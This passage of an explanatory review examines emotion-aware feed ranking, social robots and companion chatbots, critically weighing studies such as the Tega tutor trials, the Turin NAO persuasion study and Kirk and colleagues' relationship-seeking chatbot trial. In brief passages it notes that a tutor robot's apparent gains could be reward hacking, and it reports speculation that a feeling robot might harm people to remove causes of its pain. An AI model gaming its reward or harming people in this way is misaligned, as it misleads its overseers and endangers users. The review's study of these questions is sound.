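Later experimenters recruited volunteers and asked them how they felt. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 people installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

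People rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised them by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change. Surveys after the experiment showed no difference in emotion, so the effect was probably short-lived. Changing the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used X, which suggests that a platform could reduce this kind of anger without losing much activity.

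Two field experiments published in 2026 ran for longer. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week test with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. An engagement-based feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed reduced the influence of the most extreme users. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with this feed than with the engagement-based one.

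According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly any participants engaged with the divisive posts. Small groups of very active users produced most of the reactions, and the algorithm spread the posts to everyone else. So a feed can make people angry because of what others clicked on, and they can't prevent this by not clicking themselves.

The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging about well-being. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives promoted posts that were constructive, appealed to both parties, challenged political stereotypes or came from reliable news sources, and one also demoted insults and outrage. Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced hostility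 between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The feeds were delivered by a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, so participants may have seen their usual feeds on their phones.

These experiments suggest that a feed noticeably affects how people feel while they read it, but has a much smaller effect, if any, on how they feel in general. None of the experiments used personal emotion labels, and a system that chose posts according to each reader's emotional state might have a larger effect.

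### Asking people what they want

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those Twitter's ranking chose, and participants' reports of their own emotions differed in the same way.

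However, the selection was less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may want content that is bad for public debate, so a platform that serves stated preferences may still need its own rule to limit such content. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those less hostile to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

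A recommender needs to ask users fewer questions when its goals are broader. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that rank posts by the values that matter to the user, as measured by a questionnaire. A music service can ask for a mood once per session, as Deezer does with its wheel. Users answer questions about individual posts much less often than they click, so platforms train software to predict the answers. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention.

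For most recommenders, the best default is to follow the goal a person states, because the service then doesn't have to decide how they should feel. If the grieving listener asks for sad songs, the service plays them. It asks the angry reader a question such as "Do you want more posts like this?" and gives the answer more weight than the angry click. Mood matching is a reasonable guess when the person hasn't stated a goal and can easily skip the result. Mood repair is safer as an offer than as a silent change.

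A stated goal can also go out of date. Someone who asked for melancholy music every evening in March may not want it in May, and may have stopped noticing that the service still plays it. The service could let the setting expire after a few weeks and ask again.

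## Social robots that adapt to a person's emotions

A music service can ask people what mood they want, but a social robot often can't. A four-year-old may not be able to explain that a story is too hard, and an adult describing a bad day won't want to stop and pick a mood from a wheel. A robot also has to respond within seconds. Emotion sensing therefore seems more useful for robots than for recommenders, provided that a robot does better with an emotion label than without one.

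### Perceiving, choosing and expressing

*Towards a Capability Taxonomy for Autonomous Robots in Affective Human–Robot Interaction* (Sun and Wang, 2026) starts from a classic robot design in which a machine senses its surroundings, plans what to do and then acts. An emotion-aware robot likewise perceives the person's state, chooses a response and expresses it.

Besides a person's face and voice, a robot may register how close they stand, how long they take to answer and whether the answer is right. A robot that reacts to response times and correct answers can seem to understand feelings, even though these aren't emotion labels.

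A robot can express emotion with its whole body. *A Multimodal Adaptive Framework for Social Interaction with the MiRo-E Robot* (2026), from the University of Nottingham, describes 11 emotional displays for a dog-like robot. To show happiness, the robot barks, wags its tail, shakes its ears, spins round and speaks in a cheerful voice. To show anger, it flashes bright red lights, gives sharp, low-pitched barks and talks faster.

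The choice of response in between is the adaptation policy. Designers have three main ways to build one.

| | Hand-written rule | Reinforcement learning | Language model with the label in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From label to response | a programmer writes "if sad, then sing" | software learns from people's reactions which response works best in each state | the model writes a reply from the person's words and the label |
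| Main strength | easy to check | can suit each person | can respond to what the person said |
| Main weakness | same response for everyone | needs many interactions | hard to tell how much the label affected the reply |

Lim and Yalçin say that language models often lack the control and the grounding in psychological theory that earlier designs had. Designers can regain some control by combining methods, for example by writing rules into the prompt or by using reinforcement learning to choose the type of reply and a language model to write it.

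A different drawback of reinforcement learning is that a robot has to try poor responses to learn that they are poor. One solution is to involve a person. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a system in which a human trainer selects the robot's actions to try to improve the mood of a child in an emotionally difficult situation.

### Kismet and the iCat

For decades, robots could not hold a conversation, so early designers concentrated on face, voice and movement. The best-known example is Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues built at MIT in the 1990s. Kismet had no language, but according to Lim and Yalçin, it responded with emotionally appropriate posture, tone of voice and facial expressions. It inspired much of the later work on social robots.

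The iCat, a desktop robot with a cat's face, played chess with children. One research team used video of these games to train software that classified the children's emotional expressions from the outline of their upper body. Lim and Yalçin report that people preferred robots such as the iCat when the robots showed empathy through nonverbal behaviour. Such behaviour could also lengthen interactions and make people feel more engaged and better supported.

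These results also don't show that the robot needed to sense emotion. A chess program can calculate who is winning, so a robot running one can console the loser without a camera. To find out what sensing adds, researchers have to compare the robot with one that has the same game information but no emotion label.

### A tutor that learned from children's faces

Tega is a furry robot the size of a teddy bear, with a smartphone for a face. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) used it to help preschoolers learn Spanish words in their classrooms over two months. Each child and the robot played a tablet game in which they helped a cartoon toucan travel to Spain. A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, a commercial face-analysis program, to estimate the child's valence and engagement.

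Whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time, the robot's software checked four things:

- whether the child's valence was negative, medium or positive
- whether engagement was low or high
- whether the child had used the tablet in the past five seconds
- whether the last answer was right

These combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 situations. In each, the robot could give one of six emotional responses or do nothing. For example, it could act excited and say "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", or yawn and say "I'm tired."

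The software learned with SARSA, the method that EmoWare used to recommend videos. The reward was

r = 0.4 · (v + 100)/2 + 0.6 · e

where v is valence, from −100 to 100, and e is engagement, from 0 to 100. A child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 70 would produce a reward of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66. At first the robot mostly mirrored the child's state. In the first session it experimented with other responses 75% of the time, and from the third session onwards 25% of the time.

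Of the 34 children, 27 completed at least three sessions. The researchers excluded nine of these, whose native language was not English, because they did not follow the spoken directions. That left nine children with the learning robot and nine with a robot that kept its starting policy. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), although the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone.

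The comparison robot also responded to the children's faces, because the starting policy mirrored their state. So the study tested whether learning from emotion labels helps a robot, but it can't show whether a robot with labels does better than one without them.

Affdex both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so that improvement could result from reward hacking. Another weakness is that engagement made up 60% of the reward, but the only gesture that significantly changed engagement was the yawn, which lowered it.

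The children learned some Spanish words, mostly those that came up most often, such as "blue" and "monkey". But Gordon and colleagues reported no comparison of vocabulary between the two groups, so the study showed a gain from personalisation in measured valence but not in learning. The robot also never detected a lasting negative state in any child, so it could not learn how to help an unhappy one.

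### Stories matched to each child

A later Tega study, *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019), did measure learning. It involved 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Over three months, a robot told stories from picture books, asked questions and invited the child to retell the story.

One group of children had a robot that learned which books suited them, a second had a robot with a fixed curriculum, and a third had no robot. Before and after the study, the researchers tested all the children on 25 unfamiliar words. The children chose from four pictures for each word, so guessing gives an error rate of 75%.

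| | Errors before | Errors after | Extra correct answers out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 79% | 75% | 1 |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 75% | 61% | 3.5 |
| Robot that personalised the stories | 74% | 51% | about 6 |

The personalised group made significantly fewer errors than the fixed-curriculum group (p = 0.028). Park and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study in which similar children had an error rate of 53% after a person read them stories and explained the target words.

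Emotion entered the policy through facial arousal, which Affdex estimated while the child listened. The software divided each child's own arousal range into quarters, numbered n = 1 to 4, because some children are far more expressive than others. Half of the reward was for engagement:

- 25 · n if the child answered the robot's question
- 25 · (n − 5) if the child did not answer

A child in the top quarter who answered therefore earned 100 points, and one in the bottom quarter who stayed silent lost 100. The other half of the reward depended on whether the child's retelling included phrases from the story with new words or more advanced grammar.

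The personalised robot also kept a list of the words each child knew and estimated their grammar from the retellings, then used both to choose books. The robot with a fixed curriculum did neither, so the study can't separate the contribution of facial arousal from that of tracking language skills. A good teacher could achieve much of the same benefit by choosing books at the right level.

Arousal may have contributed little. The policy covered 20 situations and six types of sentence, or 120 combinations, and the robot tried each combination fewer than four times per child on average. That isn't much data for learning how a child's expression should affect the choice of book. A fourth group, whose robot tracked language but had no camera, would have shown whether arousal mattered.

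Children in the personalised group also leaned towards the robot more often and had higher skin conductance, which Park and colleagues interpret as greater engagement. However, their conductance was already higher during the opening greeting, when both robots behaved alike. These children may have been looking forward to the story, or the groups may have differed for other reasons.

### A robot that sings when a child is upset

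Some recent robots follow hand-written rules instead of learning their responses. In Faria, Godkin and da Silva Ayrosa (2025), *Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing*, the small humanoid robot NAO spent ten minutes with each of 14 children aged five to eight. They talked, copied each other's gestures, walked hand in hand and discussed pictures of animals. If a child mainly showed a negative expression, such as sadness or anger, for a minute, a rule made the robot pause, start a conversation, and sing or dance.

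Two classifiers analysed each image of the child's face, and the software gave more weight to the more decisive one:

w₁ = 1 − H₁/(H₁ + H₂), where H = −Σ p · ln p

H is the entropy of a classifier's probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly. Suppose one classifier gives a 90% probability that the child is upset and the other gives 50%. Their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, so their weights are about 0.68 and 0.32, and the weighted probability is 77%. The full method also takes earlier readings into account. The formula's weakness is that it gives a confident classifier more weight even when that classifier is wrong.

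Faria and colleagues report that negative emotions changed to neutral or positive ones in most cases. But every child had the adaptive robot, so the study had no comparison group. A child upset enough to trigger the robot's response will often calm down anyway, especially with a parent in the room, and a dance might cheer up a child whatever the robot had detected. If the robot ignored a random half of its detections, researchers could see how often children recovered without the song.

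### Hints from a robot dog

In the MiRo-E study, ten students played a guessing game with the robot dog. Each saw a picture of the end of a story and had up to 12 rounds of yes-or-no questions to work out what had happened. They played once with an adaptive version and once with a non-adaptive one. Eight preferred the adaptive version, and nine solved the story with it, compared with five with the non-adaptive one.

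In the adaptive version, the language model's prompt contained the round number, the parts of the story the player had found, and whether the player had taken more than ten seconds to respond, but no emotion labels. The researchers had built a program that estimated emotion from the face and voice, but its estimates did not influence the replies, and the study did not evaluate it. The model was instructed to give stronger hints as the game went on, so players may have solved more stories simply because they got more help.

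The result is also uncertain because there were few players. Four solved the story only with the adaptive version, and none solved it only with the other. If the two versions were equally good, all four would succeed with the same version one time in eight by chance. Each version also had its own story, so the adaptive version's story may have been easier.

The robot's emotional displays depended mostly on the game. It acted excited when its own reply contained "Yes" and sad when the reply contained "No". All ten players said the displays made the robot feel more alive, so expressing emotions can have this effect even if the robot doesn't detect any.

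### Emotion labels in conversation

In *Emotionally Adaptive Conversational Models for Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Jair and Park, 2026), the humanoid robot Pepper adapts its replies to the emotion in a person's words. The software transcribes what the person says, and a classifier gives the text an emotion label. A learned policy uses the label to select a type of response, and a language model writes the reply.

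Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes a policy in small steps. Suppose a robot's policy responds to sadness with encouragement 20% of the time, and this works better than expected. With a common setting, the training objective gives no further benefit for raising that probability above 24% in one update, which limits how much one good conversation can change the robot's behavior.

Jair and Park compared the adaptive system with a static one over two weeks and report that the adaptive system significantly improved engagement and reduced stress. Stress is more closely related to health than most outcomes studied in this field. But adaptive dialogue may be more varied than static dialogue, and people could find it more pleasant for that reason. A robot that varied its responses without using the emotion label would be a better comparison.

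The Misty II pilot, in which the robot acted as a sympathetic listener, comes closest to the ideal comparison. Pang and colleagues gave the language model the same prompt in both versions but left the emotion scores out of one. Five people talked with each version for five minutes, in random order, and rated both on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Without emotion scores | With emotion scores |
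|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.75 | 5.10 |
| Empathetic response | 4.80 | 5.35 |
| "I felt better" after the conversation | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| The robot understood my talk | 5.40 | 5.20 |

With five participants, the 0.8 difference in the average rating for feeling better amounts to four points in total. The ratings suggest that the scores made the robot seem more supportive, but not that it understood people better. The prompt also included scores for the robot's own words and movements, so the speaker's emotions may not account for all of the gain.

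Pang and colleagues also measured "distress recovery", which is how much less negative someone's words became in the turn after one with a negative valence. The average recovery was 0.34 with the emotion scores and 0.15 without. However, this measure can show recovery when only the wording has changed. If someone says "My dog died" and then "Yes, on Tuesday", the words become less negative, but the grief is probably the same. Across all turns, valence fell slightly with the scores and rose slightly without them.

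### Autism therapy

Robots in autism therapy mostly help a therapist with games and exercises. Many autistic children enjoy working with them, possibly because robots are predictable. Therapists often control the robot from a keyboard, which takes their attention away from the child. A robot that could recognise when a child was losing interest would let the therapist concentrate on the child.

Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the perception part of this problem in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*. They recorded 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, in 25-minute sessions with the NAO robot. Cameras and microphones captured the children's behaviour, and a wristband measured heart rate, skin conductance and temperature. Five trained experts watched the recordings and rated the children's valence, arousal and engagement.

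The researchers first trained one neural network on all the children, then copied and adjusted parts of it for each culture, each gender and finally each child. The personalised network estimated engagement significantly better than the shared one for 31 of the 35 children, valence for 24 and arousal for 23. Personalisation worked less well for the two Japanese girls, because their branch of the network was trained on little data.

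The average agreement between the personalised network and the experts was 59%, on a measure that runs from 0 to 100%, while agreement between the experts themselves was 55.3%. Rudovic and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean the network was better than a person. They compared it with the average of the five experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of five raters is 5r/(1 + 4r), where r is the agreement between two raters. It gives 86% here, so an ideal network could have scored well above 59%.

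The network also needs expert ratings of recordings of a new child before it can adapt to them. Each child had one session, and the network trained on part of it and estimated the ratings for the rest. In 48% of the data, at least one signal was missing, for example because the child's face was out of view or the child refused the wristband.

The researchers calculated these estimates after the sessions, so NAO did not use them to adapt its behaviour. The gain was in perception, and the study has no results on liking, learning or health. It also measured engagement as perceived by outside observers, who may misjudge children whose expressions are unusual.

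Errors in emotion recognition matter more once a robot learns from its estimates. *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey, warns that a system that learns from the estimated emotions of autistic children may end up with a poor policy. It also reports a suspicion that emotionally adaptive robots could overwhelm some of these children.

Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026) say in *Guidelines for Emotion Recognition in Robot-Supported Interventions in Autism* that reliable emotion recognition for autistic children doesn't exist yet. They based their recommendations on two literature reviews and on sessions in North Macedonia, Poland, the United Kingdom and Turkey, where researchers controlled a robot called Kaspar while sensors recorded the children. The guidelines cover topics such as which signals to record, how to process the data and how autistic people express emotions.

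Questionnaires, focus groups and an expert review indicated that the guidelines were understandable and adequately described, but these methods can't show whether children benefit when therapists follow the guidelines. There is better evidence for the robots themselves. Wrobel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which therapy with a robot improved autistic children's social functioning, but not their emotional or motor functioning. A similar trial could test emotion sensing by giving every child the same robot and switching the sensing on for half of them.

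### Companion robots and "over 90%" accuracy

Companies sell robots as companions. Sony's robot dog AIBO recognises faces and displays emotions. Carers use PARO, a soft robotic seal, mainly with people who have dementia. PARO has sensors for touch, sound, light, temperature and posture. A robot like this can respond to stroking without estimating how the person feels.

People who labelled emotions in AffectNet, a large public collection of face images, agreed with each other only about 61% of the time, according to Rudovic and colleagues. It would therefore be hard for a companion robot to recognise more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy in a living room. If a maker claimed such a score, it would probably come from an easier test, such as one with actors who exaggerate their expressions.

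The measured accuracy of an emotion recognition program depends heavily on the test. The MiRo-E researchers' unused emotion program was 89% accurate on recordings of professional actors expressing seven emotions, while the network it used to analyse faces was 67% accurate on AffectNet images.

Accuracy can also fall in live use. In the NAO study, the face classifier was 92% accurate on recorded data and 85% accurate during the sessions. For speech, accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. A buyer should therefore ask whether the maker tested the robot live, on people like those who will use it, and whether the emotion labels used to measure accuracy came from actors, observers or the users.

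Even if a robot really were 90% accurate, checking someone's emotion once a minute for 12 hours would produce 720 estimates a day, about 72 of them wrong.

People can enjoy a companion robot that doesn't sense emotion. In *Individual Differences in Social and Emotional Responses to Robotic Dining Companions* (Fong, Soufargi and colleagues, 2026), 22 people shared a meal with a NAO robot that could chat and detect mealtime activity. Participants prone to negative moods reported high enjoyment.

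Whether people enjoy a device is also a poor guide to whether it improves their health. In *Affective Communication via Haptic Technology*, Nunez, Radosz-Knawa and colleagues (2026) gave 16 older people in a care facility a huggable device for exchanging hugs at a distance. Most liked it, but it did not significantly reduce their loneliness or physical signs of stress. Before paying extra for emotion recognition, a care home should ask for a trial that compares the same robot with the feature on and off and measures loneliness or stress.

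## What simulated empathy does to people

A robot simulates empathy when it says "I'm sorry you had a bad day" only because its software has labelled someone sad. Lim and Yalçin distinguish affective empathy, which means catching another person's emotion, from cognitive empathy, which means working out what the person feels and why. A robot imitates affective empathy when it droops because someone sounds sad, and cognitive empathy when it asks whether an exam went badly.

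Simulated empathy raises three separate questions: whether it changes how people feel or act, whether it leads them to believe that the machine has feelings, and whether that belief harms them. A person can take comfort from a robot without believing that it feels anything, or falsely believe that it has feelings without being harmed.

### A robot that matched students' emotions

In autumn 2024, Buracchio and colleagues had 42 university students in Turin talk with a NAO robot for 15 to 20 minutes. NAO asked about their exams and tried to persuade them that enough sleep and moderate caffeine improve academic results. The robot matched its lines to the emotion in each student's last answer for 27 of the students and followed a neutral script for the other 15.

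The matching was based only on people's words. Online services transcribed each answer and translated it into English, and a program used an emotion dictionary to pick the main emotion. For NAO's next line, the researchers had prepared eight versions with ChatGPT, and the robot spoke one of them. Its eyes also changed colour, for example to blue for sadness or red for anger. The neutral robot's eye lights stayed off.

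Afterwards, students filled in one questionnaire about the robot's mental states, such as whether it could feel happy or scared, and another about its empathy. The table shows average scores. The last column gives the p-value calculated from the t-value in the paper, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation within the groups.

| | Neutral robot | Matching robot | p-value in the paper | p-value implied by t |
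|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and understanding | 21.5 | 25.5 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Emotions | 15.1 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| Desires and intentions | 19.3 | 21.9 | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| Emotional responsiveness | 22.3 | 29.1 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| Understanding and trust | 15.5 | 19.4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Students attributed more mind and more empathy to the matching robot, but the result for desires and intentions isn't statistically significant. The size of the first three gaps is hard to interpret because the paper gives a maximum score of 10 for each kind of mental state but reports averages of 15 to 26.

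The matching robot was no more persuasive overall. Students rated their agreement with six statements about sleep and caffeine before and after the conversation. Buracchio and colleagues report a significant change on only one statement. In the matching group, agreement that moderate caffeine helps academic performance rose from 2.9 to 3.6 out of 7. But they give a p-value of 0.158, well above the usual limit of 0.05, and their t-value implies a p-value of about 0.63.

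The researchers also offered each student a drink. Just over half of the matching group chose one with caffeine, compared with 27% of the neutral group, but the difference was not significant. The choice of drink was a poor test, since one coffee fits within the two to four cups a day that NAO recommended.

One result does favour the matching robot. Eight of the 27 students who talked to it said they were willing to change how they study, while nobody in the neutral group did. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20. But the students said this minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they changed anything.

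The scores and the persuasion results exclude three matching conversations that fell below the researchers' 75% accuracy limit and five more with technical faults. All 15 neutral conversations are included. The 19 remaining students may have spoken more clearly or put their feelings into plainer words than the eight who were excluded. The 75% limit was also fairly lenient, because an exact match earned one point and a closely related emotion half a point. A robot that got six emotions right and six nearly right would have passed.

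The comparison also can't show whether students responded to being understood or just to a livelier robot. The matching robot said things like "I've felt frustrated", while the neutral one mostly asked plain questions. A third robot that spoke equally emotional lines at random would have separated these two explanations.

### A sad robot and a necklace

Children may be easier to influence. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), 22 children aged 6 to 11 each designed a bead necklace with QTrobot, a humanoid robot with a screen for a face. The child picked a bead and showed it to the robot, which looked happy or sad. The child could then keep the bead or swap it for another. The robot sensed no emotion because an experimenter controlled it remotely, so the study tested only how a robot's expressions affect children.

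Children swapped the bead 124 times out of 132 (94%) after the robot displayed sadness and 15 times out of 132 (11%) after it displayed happiness. Whether the robot used its face, its body or both made no significant difference.

LuxAI, the company that makes QTrobot, wrote that children often changed their decision "to please the robot". Zibetti and colleagues treat that as one of several possible explanations. The children may also have felt sorry for the robot or thought the game required them to change the bead. When the sad robot used both its face and its body, it also shook its head, which plainly means "no". But a frown alone worked about as well, in 41 of 44 cases.

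The researchers didn't interview the children or test an unemotional signal such as a red light, so the children may have been following feedback rather than feeling empathy. They also lost nothing by giving up a blue bead, but the same readiness to comply would matter if a robot looked sad whenever a child wanted to stop playing.

### Do people believe that the machine feels?

A student who has just heard a robot say it felt frustrated may tick "a little" when asked whether the robot can feel emotions, and mean only that it acted as if it did. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked separately whether AI seems conscious and whether it really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain.

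They used a chatbot, not a robot, and varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers found a list of numbers, v, that represents this behaviour inside the language model Llama 3.1. They then changed the model's internal state h while it wrote:

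h′ = h + s · v

The study tested the chatbot at five strengths from −1 to 1. Positive strengths made it warmer and more personal, and negative ones made it colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

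After four weeks, people who had used a relationship-seeking AI scored 11 points higher (out of 100) on whether AI seems conscious, and 5 points higher on whether it really is, than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief a month later. Repeated exposure therefore seems to shift this belief, but only a little within a month.

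### The deception argument

Critics of simulated empathy often call it deception. The best-known versions of the argument come from Amanda and Noel Sharkey, British researchers who write on the ethics of robots, and from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT. It can be set out in five premises:

1. The robot behaves as if it has feelings for the person.
2. It has no feelings.
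3. Its behaviour leads the person to believe that it does.
4. The belief leaves the person worse off, for example by making them trust the robot too much or neglect other people.
5. Designers who cause harm through a false belief have done wrong, even if they did not intend to deceive anyone.

The Sharkeys' main contribution is the fifth premise. They judge deception by its effect on the deceived, so a designer's good intentions do not excuse it. Turkle's objection concerns the first two premises. Lim and Yalçin report that she strongly opposes machines that put up an emotional façade, and they note that faking an emotion can count as manipulation between people.

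The Turin robot, a NAO, satisfies the first premise even in its neutral version, which ended by telling students that it felt relieved about the upcoming exams, though it had none to take. It is safe to assume the second premise for a robot that chooses among eight prepared lines.

Lim and Yalçin consider what it would take for a robot to have real feelings, which would make the second premise false. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio ties feelings to a body that can flourish or be in distress, so a low battery might be a robot's version of hunger. Lim has built a simple robot based on this idea that learned by interacting with human caregivers. But Lim and Yalçin doubt that a programmed table of bad states and reactions would amount to feeling. They also warn that a robot with real feelings could suffer, and might try to remove the causes of its pain, including people. Giving robots real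 empathy would therefore be a much riskier remedy than no longer having them simulate it.

In reply to the third premise, defenders say that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most adults do, but knowing it doesn't prevent attachment. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, note that owners mourned the discontinued home robots Jibo and Kuri while fully acknowledging that the robots were artificial. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise says that conversations can become personally meaningful to people who understand the technology.

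Such adults are not deceived, but they may still be harmed. A label saying "this is a machine" would not help them much, because they already know. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that a rational reminder can correct an emotional response, and cite research in which some people took a chatbot for a human even after being told otherwise. Children, however, believe in unfamiliar things more readily when they meet them in the real world, especially when they are happy, according to evidence cited by Yang and colleagues. The third premise is therefore most plausible for the users of toys and tutoring robots.

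In reply to the fourth premise, defenders say the comfort is real, whatever produces it. In the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, relationship researchers agree that chatbots' responses can create feelings of connection. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood was 2.5 points out of 100 better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. But the advantage shrank with each session, and after four weeks the two groups didn't differ in emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

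Ifländer and colleagues add that the harm may extend beyond the user. Someone who gets used to a companion that never misunderstands or needs anything may lose patience with friends, which hurts the friends too. This could happen over years, so four-week trials can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Comforting people doesn't justify pretending to have feelings if they can get the same help without the pretence. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants found relationship-seeking chatbots no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging by 11 points in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth. Making chatbots cold isn't a good alternative, though. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A designer could keep a friendly tone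 and leave out the claims to have feelings, but the researchers changed both together, so we can't tell from the trial how well that would work.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Researchers use "attachment" for many things, including liking a robot and being sorry to lose it. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) propose a stricter test based on research on infants and animals. They define an attachment as a lasting tie to one particular individual, whom the person turns to for comfort when distressed and uses as a secure base for exploring. They treat the affective social bond as a separate kind of tie, in which the person prefers this partner to a similar alternative and the partner measurably affects the person's body, for example by reducing stress. They find that claims about attachment to robots often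 go beyond what the underlying studies show.

The trials of emotional reliance have the same weakness, because most of them measure attachment with questionnaires. They also used chatbots rather than robots, and none tested whether detecting a person's emotions affected their reliance.

The table gives more results from Kirk and colleagues' trial. Each figure is the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, in points out of 100.

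| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, rather than at the strongest setting. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like one at about 0.3, so ordinary chatbots were already near the level that creates the most attachment.

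Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. But the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random ups and downs would put about a quarter of people in each. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. The relationship-seeking version produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics.

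In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the longer conversations.

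For a given amount of use, people with the expressive voice depended on the chatbot slightly less than people who typed. But they also used it for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4). If an expressive voice increases dependence by making people talk more, holding time constant hides that effect.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same trial. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Yet Fang and colleagues found that this group depended on the chatbot less than people with open-ended conversations did, and preferring AI is different from being unable to do without it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that chatbots caused the change over the four weeks.

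A smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), found a similar split. People who used a chatbot for emotional conversations for five weeks became more attached to it than a comparison group did, but reported no significant rise in dependence overall. The heaviest users did report more withdrawal symptoms.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

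Longer-term evidence is weaker because people choose whether to keep using a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The study adjusted for dropout, but people whose friendships were already fading might both use the app more and feel worse. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence does not establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

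### The end of Moxie

The clearest case of attachment to an emotion-sensing robot is Moxie, a blue robot about a foot tall that the American company Embodied made for children. Ackerman, in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, described weekly themes such as kindness and empathy, which children explored by helping the robot with missions. The designers also limited its use by making Moxie act tired and go to sleep if a child played for too long.

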